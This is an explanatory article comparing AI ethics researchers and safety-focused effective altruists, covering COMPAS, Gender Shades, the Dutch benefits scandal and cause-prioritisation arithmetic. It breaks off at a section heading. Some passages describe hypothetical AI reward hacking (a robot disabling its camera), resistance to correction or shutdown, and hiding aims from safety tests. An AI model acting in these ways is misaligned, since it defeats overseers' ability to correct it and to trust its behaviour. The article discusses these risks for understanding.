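# AI ethics researchers and safety-focused effective altruists: how two communities concerned with AI relate to each other

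## Who are the two communities, and where did they come from?

AI ethics researchers and safety-focused effective altruists both warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics researchers study how AI systems affect people and institutions, focusing on fairness, accountability, transparency and power. They ask, for example, whether a hiring program rejects qualified women, or who is responsible when police software identifies the wrong man. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. During the 2010s, some of its members decided that they could do the most good by preventing catastrophes from very capable AI, including human extinction. They and the organisations that EA donors fund for the same purpose are the safety-focused effective altruists. The two communities developed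 separately, and the worst hostility between them came only after 2020.

### Fairness becomes a research field

A convenient starting date for AI ethics as an organised field is December 2014, when a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) met in Montreal. It ran alongside one of the main conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from examples. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. The organisers asked computer scientists for formal definitions of fairness, programs whose workings a person could follow, and ways to test whether an existing system complied with a policy. The data scientist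 Cathy O'Neil attended and described the day in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She was delighted that the workshop existed. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, almost nobody she knew of was paying attention to them.

The subject became famous in May 2016, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, about a program called COMPAS that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. COMPAS produced scores from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, including ones about parents in jail, friends who took drugs and fights at school. Defendants answered some of the questions, and staff filled in others from criminal records. Race was not among the questions. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked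 who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score (47.7 percent, compared with 28.0 percent of black defendants).

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the reporters had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Both sides had a point, for a mathematical reason. The newsroom's own note on its method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), reported that the score predicted reoffending correctly about as often for black defendants (63 percent)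 as for white ones (59 percent). It also reported that black defendants in the county reoffended at a higher rate overall.

Together, those two facts make unequal errors almost inevitable. In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,000 people, 500 in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. A score catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 300, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 percent of those who would not reoffend. A flag is therefore equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first. As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can equalise all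 of these measures at once, and a court cannot determine from statistics which of them matters most.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that a processing mistake in the newsroom's data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake had little effect on the error rates central to the story. A deeper problem is that everyone in the dispute measured reoffending by new arrests or charges, and who gets arrested depends on the police as well as on the offender.

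The other founding study concerned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They first looked at two standard collections of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other. So they built their own, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin type of each face on a standard six-point scale. The programs' error rates, in percent, came out like this:

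| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company could have looked at the last column and thought its product was ready for sale. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and showed people of many skin tones. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's mistakes on those portraits involved darker-skinned women. The study has limits. It tested how well programs guess a person's sex, whereas police want software that recognises who the person is. Buolamwini and Gebru also acknowledged that the errors might be due to face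 shapes or styles of dress that are associated with skin colour and were rare in the training data.

They presented the work in February 2018 at New York University, at the first conference to grow out of the FAT/ML workshops. The conference was then called FAT* and has been called ACM FAccT since 2020. Organizers expected more than 450 people, including lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, for 17 peer-reviewed papers. One of the prizes went to a paper on how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair. Fairness had been a niche topic with a few papers a year, but *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) already described it as a major subfield.

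### Charity meets superintelligence

Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord and others in Oxford founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial part of their income to charities that do a lot of good per pound. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023) traces the inspiration partly to Peter Singer, a philosopher who has argued since the 1970s that people have an obligation to help those in extreme poverty. A second group, 80,000 Hours, started in 2011 to advise people on careers rather than donations. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the growing community then needed a name. According to his *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people chose the term on 3 December 2011, while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella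 for the two groups.

The worry about superintelligent machines is older than effective altruism and came from different people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and self-described decision theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions vary. They feared that if its makers described its goal badly, such a system might skillfully pursue the wrong goal and resist anyone who tried to correct it. Making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or society intend is usually called alignment.

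Two further ideas explain why some people would put AI safety ahead of malaria. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If safe AI could let humanity settle other star systems, then trillions of future lives depend on making AI safe. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) credits that thought experiment to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Longtermism makes the case for preventing extinction much stronger, but someone who cares only about people alive today also has reason to prevent it.

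Holden Karnofsky's career shows most clearly how the two lines met. He helped build Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described coming across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and finding parts of it intriguing and parts senseless. He supposed that the experts must have good reasons for their calm. One likely reason, he thought, was that people could build AI as a tool that answers questions instead of an agent that acts by itself. Then he got to know machine-learning researchers, watched how they received Bostrom's book, heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico, and changed his mind. Also in 2016, Open Philanthropy announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority. It judged causes by their importance,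 neglectedness and tractability, and rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability.

Not everyone in the movement was convinced that AI should be a priority. At an EA conference in 2018, a speaker argued in a talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that AI's importance to the long-run future was not enough to justify prioritizing it. People's work would also have to be able to change the outcome in a lasting way.

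### A cleaning robot and a shared conference

Philosophers' fears about superintelligence gave engineers little practical work to do until *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out problems they could work on. The six researchers, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour in machine-learning systems, and sorted the causes by where the design goes wrong. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns from a numerical reward.

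If the designer writes down the wrong goal, a cleaning robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess and collects its reward (reward hacking). Even when the goal is right, it is sometimes impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should keep a lost phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask the owner every time (scalable oversight). The other two problems arise during learning. A robot must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket as an experiment (safe exploration), and habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

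None of these problems is easy to fix, as the vase example shows. A designer can penalise the robot for knocking over the vase, but a room holds countless other things to break. If the robot instead loses reward for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, it will try to stop everything from changing, including whatever the people in the room are doing. A better approach is to compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solution, but they gave the field a set of problems that people could study through experiments.

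"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that talk of superintelligent agents was unnecessary for discussing accidents and could make the discussion speculative. It also expressed strong support for work on privacy, security and fairness.

Such friendliness was fairly normal at the time. In February 2018, three weeks before FAT*, another new conference met in New Orleans: the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two scientific associations, AAAI and ACM, had set up together. AAAI/ACM's call for papers listed fairness and transparency along with value alignment, "human-level AI" and "controlling AI". The programme from AAAI/ACM (2018) put a session on value alignment directly before one on bias and fairness, in the same room and under the same chairman. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on civil rights, a public panel discussed superhuman intelligence, and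 the sponsors included IBM and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. More than 300 people came and the conference sold out, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The shared programme does not prove that the two communities worked together.

### Why the labels mislead

"AI safety" is the hardest of the names to define. Here it means research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. David Krueger, a safety researcher who worries about extinction himself, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people took up the phrase around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make the existential worry respectable by grouping it with practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The phrase came to include researchers who don't see their work as existential safety. When Krueger became a research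 director at the British government's AI institute, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" one. Others use the phrase in the narrow sense. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the whole field by the long-term risks of AGI, yet names as its landmark paper "Concrete Problems", which had avoided focusing on superintelligence.

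Many AI safety researchers are not effective altruists, and most effective altruists do not work on AI. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to buy bed nets is as much an effective altruist as one who works at an AI institute. Many researchers belong to neither community or are involved in both.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, make the fullest case against the two-camp picture, which they call a false binary. They object to calling discrimination "near-term", since it will persist for a long time, and to calling loss of control of AI "long-term" if it could do serious damage within a decade. They also argue that longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that someone singled out by a biased police system has no safety problem. They then list questions on which people disagree, such as whether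 intelligence can be measured, whether openly released AI models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Positions on these may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Both the political left and right include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who scoff at that fear.

Their evidence consists of examples and published disputes. They knew of no comprehensive map of opinion, so we can only guess how many people fit neither stereotype. Journalists who have tried to map opinion agree that there are more than two groups. ITPro Today counted four factions, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, described a range of competing voices.

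Three other parties matter to the relationship between these communities. Accelerationists, some of whom use the label "e/acc", want AI to advance as fast as possible and tend to see both communities as the same nuisance. AI companies build the systems in dispute and employ people from both communities, but some now oppose the safety camp in politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump were backing political funds that call its members "doomers". Governments write the rules that all the others want to influence, and a few, like Britain's, hire their own safety researchers.

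Bristow and colleagues capitalize Ethics and Alignment to mark them as stereotypes, but they keep the two-camp picture because people argue with these stereotypes in mind and use them to decide whom to trust. The communities also differ in real ways. They come from different disciplines, and many of their members have never had much to do with each other. According to Bristow and colleagues, the safety side mostly reasons in utilitarian terms, about the greatest number of people, including future ones, while the ethics side gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Their main disagreement is over whether people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control. The safety side thinks they will, while the ethics side thinks this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all, and so naturally questions why the safety side wants so much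 money.

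## How does each community expect its work to reduce harm?

A theory of change is the series of steps by which a group expects its work to achieve its goal. Safety-focused effective altruists begin by comparing the world's problems and choosing the one where an extra person or dollar should do the most good. AI ethics researchers usually begin with a harm somebody has already suffered and work back to the people who had the power to prevent it.

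### Choosing a cause by arithmetic

Effective altruists compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, used these factors when it made AI risk a priority in 2016. A version with numbers appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is how much better the world would become if people solved the whole problem. Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour already go towards it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the present effort. As *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out, the three multiply together:

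good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The last term makes a big difference. An extra million dollars adds 10 percent to the budget of a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.01 percent to one that spends $10 billion. If the fields are otherwise alike, the money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller one.

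80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much good. It uses expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of solving an entire problem gets the same score as one that would certainly solve a tenth of it. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the group concluded in 2016 that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of its ten recommended areas.

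80,000 Hours admits that the method has weaknesses. It calls its estimates of what one extra worker achieves "extremely approximate". It also warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly, so that malaria seems more pressing than global health as a whole. A problem may also be neglected for a good reason. Ageing, for example, causes an enormous amount of illness and few institutes study it directly, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. *Against neglectedness*, an essay from inside the movement, argues that effective altruists prize neglectedness with very little justification.

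For AI, that factor has also changed since 2016. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) describes AI safety as a small technical field that became big and well funded. An extra dollar therefore adds proportionally less to the field than it once did, and the case for working on AI safety now depends more on the scale of the danger.

### Getting ready before the danger arrives

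In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart lies mostly on the safety side, gives the argument for expecting such a large danger from AI. He argues that people can build a machine far superior to themselves in the abilities needed to take over the world, and that they may do so in the not-too-distant future. The fear that this machine would pursue the wrong goal and resist correction rests on two further claims, that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off.

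Such a machine would also have reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, so safety tests might find nothing wrong with it. Safety-focused effective altruists therefore want the work done early, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to learn from it.

Technical research is the most direct route. Researchers try to give AI systems the right goals, limit what a system can do if its goals turn out to be wrong, and work out what a model is doing by examining its internals. The resulting methods reduce harm only if they are ready in time and developers adopt them.

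Some people take jobs inside AI companies because few companies build the most capable systems, and an employee can test a model before release, when there is still time to change it or hold it back. Häggström notes, for instance, that persuasion is one of the four main categories of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI monitors in its models. This approach depends on managers listening to warnings that may cost them money. An employee who makes a product safer may also help the company build a more capable one sooner.

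Policy advice is meant to cover companies that would not act voluntarily. Olvera, a former diplomat, tracked which countries had AI rules in 2023. Most of the people Olvera knows in AI safety work on practical matters such as computer chips, cybersecurity and stopping buyers from getting round export controls. Many would rather not be called "AI safety".

Researchers and policy advisers take years to train, so effective altruists have also funded courses and fellowships, which they call field-building, well before anyone could be sure the graduates would be needed. According to Olvera, this has worked well enough to change the field, since many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no particular interest in effective altruism.

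All these routes take time, and there may be less of it than their planners assumed. According to Häggström, estimates of how long it might be before AI could rival humans for control ran to decades in 2020 but were often under ten years by 2024. He added that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for alignment. Large parts of the safety community had begun to feel that research would not be enough and that somebody might have to slow AI development.

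### From documented harm to accountability

AI ethics researchers usually start by documenting a harm. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS and the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in face-analysis programs both gave outsiders evidence they could use in their arguments. The face-analysis findings soon led Microsoft, IBM and Face++ to release new versions that made substantially fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women.

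Auditing turns such one-off discoveries into regular inspection. An auditor needs access to the system and should preferably be independent of its owner. Owners rarely volunteer for audits, so journalists and campaigners often have to investigate without their help. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports led an international investigation of programs that look for benefit fraud. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, such programs in Denmark and France rated people as higher risk because of their nationality or low income.

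Ethics researchers also want the people affected by a system to have a say in its design. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list participatory design among the field's main remedies, along with institutional governance and strong regulation. Part of the reason is practical, since the people affected may know about problems the designers have missed. For example, a parent knows how easily a form goes in late when a child is ill, but a programmer at the tax office may never have thought about it.

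None of this makes anyone change a profitable or politically popular system, so the next step is to force them, through the courts or through pressure from workers. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a program that combined personal data from many agencies to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Workers have power because companies cannot easily replace the engineers who build these systems. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The company also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025. A promise won by protest can disappear when the protesters have less power, which is one reason to want a law as well.

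In this view, some systems should not exist in any form. An engineer might respond to a biased fraud detector by collecting better data, while an ethics researcher may ask why a government should predict fraud from personal profiles at all. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

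### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The commission had good reason to worry. The Dutch state refunds part of what parents spend on childcare, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to pick out applications that were likely to be wrong. The model learned from experience, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it received higher risk scores. If a score was high, the authority suspended the payments and an official investigated, without being able to see what had raised the score.

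Much of the damage came from what people did next. If a signature was missing, officials could reclaim everything the family had received. When a parent owed more than €3,000, they automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out repayment in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. The authority also had to recover enough from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so it had a reason to seize money whether or not the accusation was true. Families went into debt and lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children. The scandal became public in 2018 and led the government to resign in January 2021.

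Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the affair. The official figures count people wronged by the whole affair, not only by the model. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

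Even that count is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported that, according to the newspaper NRC's sources, at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. Officials had assumed that these parents lost their benefits without receiving a warning letter, but records showed that many had received one. The minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She wrote that the records prove only that a standard letter was sent, not how parents responded, and she refused to reopen the files.

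Putting things right has been slow and expensive. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament, puts the cost at about €6.9 billion up to the end of 2025 and the expected total at no more than €11.6 billion. The government hopes to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026, one of the bodies handling claims for further damages was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

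### An illustration: two ways to spend the same money

Suppose a donor in 2013 can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. The first is an audit that is almost certain to make the Dutch tax authority repair its system, including the rules on repayment, before it wrongs 43,753 families. The second is AI safety research that cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million. These assumptions are invented, and nobody has measured the second project's effect.

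With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but only 8 if the true reduction is one in a billion.

Longtermists would also count the people who come later. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the far-future effects of our actions matter most. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument gives a deliberately modest estimate of how many people might live in that future. Ten billion lives per century for a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, comes to 100,000 trillion lives. Even if humanity has only a 0.1 percent chance of lasting that long, the expected number is still 100 trillion.

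| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives, counting people alive now | Expected lives, counting 100 trillion future people too |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | about 100 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | about 100,000 |

If only living people count and the cut is one in a million, the two projects are equally good choices for the donor if wronging five or six families is as bad as one death. That is a hard judgement, and reasonable people could choose either project. If the cut is one in a billion, the audit is clearly better unless one death is worse than wronging more than 5,000 families.

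Counting future people reverses that answer. Even at one in a billion, the research saves more than two expected lives for every family the audit would protect, and in the upper row it saves about 2,300. The 8,000 expected lives saved among people alive now make up less than 0.01% of the total, so leaving them out would change almost nothing.

Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate is much higher. *Paper summary* reports that they put the expected future population at 10^24 (a trillion trillion) or more, allowing for space settlement and digital minds. At that size, reducing the risk by one in a billion billion would still be worth a million lives.

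Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preventing catastrophes, without appealing to longtermism. In the illustration, that means using only the middle column, where the size of the cut determines the result.

### Are the probabilities invented?

Ethics researchers object that such probabilities are made up. Auditors can count wrongly accused parents, even if they argue about the total, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate a probability. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, called the whole idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In the table, the number of Dutch victims falls by almost half if NRC's sources are right, while changing one unmeasured probability cuts the value of the safety project by a factor of a thousand. Anyone free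 to choose both the probability and the size of the population can make nearly any project look worthwhile or worthless.

Effective altruists reply that ignoring an unprecedented risk also means assuming a probability, one close to zero, and that this assumption needs defending. They note that every kind of event was unprecedented before it first happened. Häggström calls it "epistemically reckless" to use uncertainty as an excuse to assume that superhuman AI is decades away or impossible. He also complains that the ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain where the argument for it goes wrong.

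The reply is useful against someone who says the risk is zero. It is much less useful to a donor, who needs to know how far a particular project would lower the risk. A person could believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and still have no idea whether a given grant would reduce that chance by one in a million, leave it unchanged or increase it. The audit has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Deleting the citizenship question would have been easy, but families would still have faced ruin over a missing signature unless somebody also changed the repayment rules.

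Another objection is that totals don't show who bears the harm. A sum of expected lives is the same whether losses fall at random or on the same people every time. In the Netherlands, the government caused the harm, and it fell disproportionately on immigrant and low-income families. Roytburg and Miller describe the fear of "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with every speculative danger. That wait could be very long if future people outweigh the living by more than ten thousand to one. The essay *Against longtermism* similarly objects that, under strong longtermism, people should ignore the effects of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years.

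Effective altruists can answer that counting everyone equally is also a kind of justice, particularly towards people not yet born, who cannot vote or protest. 80,000 Hours also invites readers who disagree with it to use their own definition of scale in the scoring system, which could give extra weight to the worst off. But extra weight would not account for the Dutch parents' claim against the government that wronged them, and that claim is no weaker if someone finds a better use for the money.

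### Can engineers use the advice?

Safety researchers have their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument. Engineers who ask an ethics researcher what to do may hear that their system should be just or inclusive, but not what to change in the model's architecture or training. Because engineers can't carry out such a recommendation, it doesn't protect anyone.

Sometimes the complaint is fair, but Amnesty's recommendations show where it goes wrong. *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (Amnesty International, 2021) calls on all governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores. A programmer could delete the citizenship field in minutes. Finding other data that reveal the same information, such as postcodes, would take longer, but an engineer can do that too. Amnesty's other recommendations are also clear,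 but they are for ministers and managers: a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, compulsory human rights assessments at every stage from design to use, independent oversight, and compensation for people whom the model selected partly for their nationality.

An ethics researcher would add that it is often a mistake to look only at the model. Retraining could not have removed the rule that fraud detection had to pay for itself, because that rule was not in the model. Better engineering could not have settled the dispute over COMPAS either.

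Alignment also suffers from vague terms. "Human values" is no more precise than "justice", and researchers still disagree about how to express those values in a form that a machine can learn. Safety researchers still consider alignment a worthwhile goal despite this vagueness.

### What counts as evidence, and who decides?

The two communities disagree about how much proof people need before they act. Ethics researchers trust documented cases, which outsiders can check, but the documentation tends to come late. The Dutch model went into use in 2013, four government advisory bodies warned about the benefits system in 2016 and 2017, and the public learned of the scandal in 2018. Waiting for such documentation makes no sense if the harm would kill everyone. Safety-focused effective altruists, who rely on forecasts, can act earlier, but they may spend years preparing for something that was never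 going to happen, without any event that would reveal the mistake. The difference is smaller in practice, since an impact assessment done before launch is also a forecast, though it has more past cases to draw on.

Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the institutions and histories around the system. Safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. In the Dutch case, better control would have helped little because the tax authority wanted the wrong thing. A model that did exactly what it wanted would have found families from whom the authority could recover money. Conversely, a well-run, accountable public body could still lose control of a system it did not understand, and good intentions would not restore that control.

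Neither community's method settles who has the right to decide. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about an issue much more than the average person should expect to have correspondingly more impact by working on it. On this view, if the public has little interest in future generations, that is a reason for a small group to act on their behalf. To many ethics researchers, this sounds like a few people choosing everyone's future. They think the people who will live with a system should help decide whether it gets built. But people who are not yet born cannot take part in that decision, so their interests will be represented only if someone else speaks for them.

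Shulman and Thornley concede part of the ethics side's point. They argue that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now. They propose that governments use standard cost-benefit analysis instead. Voters could accept or reject such a policy in the usual way, although they would still depend on experts who disagree about the probabilities.

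## How is each community organised, and how separate is their research?

People usually learn what counts as good evidence where they train, and the two communities train in different places. AI safety developed around student groups, web forums and short fellowships, many of them outside universities. AI ethics relies more on academic departments, conferences and a few independent institutes. Several researchers have recently tried to measure how separate the two fields are, and their results seem at first to disagree.

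### Forums, fellowships and trust

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums, and decides to make a career of reducing the risks from AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers others have posted on the forums, all without needing a university department's approval.

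People who want to do research often apply for a fellowship. The best known, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Newcomers can also enter through prize competitions, where a good answer to a question the community cares about can win them money and attention.

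Safety researchers often publish preprints, papers posted online before reviewers have approved them. Many also post on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They do this partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers who expect AGI within two years may not want to wait that long.

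A person's standing on the forums depends heavily on what other members think of their posts. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Members also expect a certain style. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of interviews from Berkeley, describes a writer called Adrian who thinks in parables and anecdotes. Before posting on LessWrong, he rewrites everything with citations and explicit arguments because he believes rationalists might otherwise dismiss it. Readers enforce these standards informally, and an outsider may not know what they are.

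Safety researcher David Krueger has reported the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the main machine-learning conferences. Some said they did not know how to write that kind of paper, and others that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. A third reason was that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, which means that people outside their circle seldom check their work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, complain that newcomers who study the insides of language models keep reinventing methods that their field already has.

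AI safety research extends well beyond a small online community, though. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and university interest has grown since. *What holds AI safety together?* lists 200 papers that its compilers believe practitioners would regard as the canon, and those papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers at ten ordinary peer-reviewed conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent over that period.

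### Departments, conferences and institutes

An AI ethics researcher is more likely to start with a doctorate, in computer science or in a subject such as law, sociology or philosophy. The most important places to publish are FAccT and AIES, two conferences that began in 2018. By Silva and Oduro's count, FAccT grew from 70 accepted papers in 2020 to 206 in 2025, and AIES grew from 68 to 238. Researchers can also publish in journals. *AI Safety* (2024) mentions *AI & Society*, which is more than thirty years old, and the more recent *AI and Ethics* and *Critical AI*.

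Some of the best-known AI ethics researchers work at independent institutes instead of universities. The AI Now Institute dates from November 2017, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Data & Society, in New York, employs social scientists who study how people build and use AI. Timnit Gebru, who worked with Joy Buolamwini to measure the errors of face-analysis programs, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

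People find their way into AI ethics through friends and reading groups, much like the imaginary safety student, though with a different reading list. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers describe feeling alienated from the computer scientists around them, who did not treat their concerns as respectable research. They found mentors with similar experiences and a group of critical scholars based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of the three led a session there on a paper about the eugenic ideas behind modern AI, and afterwards they wondered why it had felt so much better than their usual seminars.

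Some AI ethics researchers have also had trouble with peer review. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both of Data & Society, knew of several papers about power in the AI industry that had failed to find a publisher. They told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that reviewers had objected to the papers for naming power or for sounding too negative about the research community. Burrell and Metcalf therefore arranged a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors were sympathetic to such work and peer-reviewed one another's papers. This somewhat resembles the safety researchers' decision to build their own forums.

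### AI safety under study

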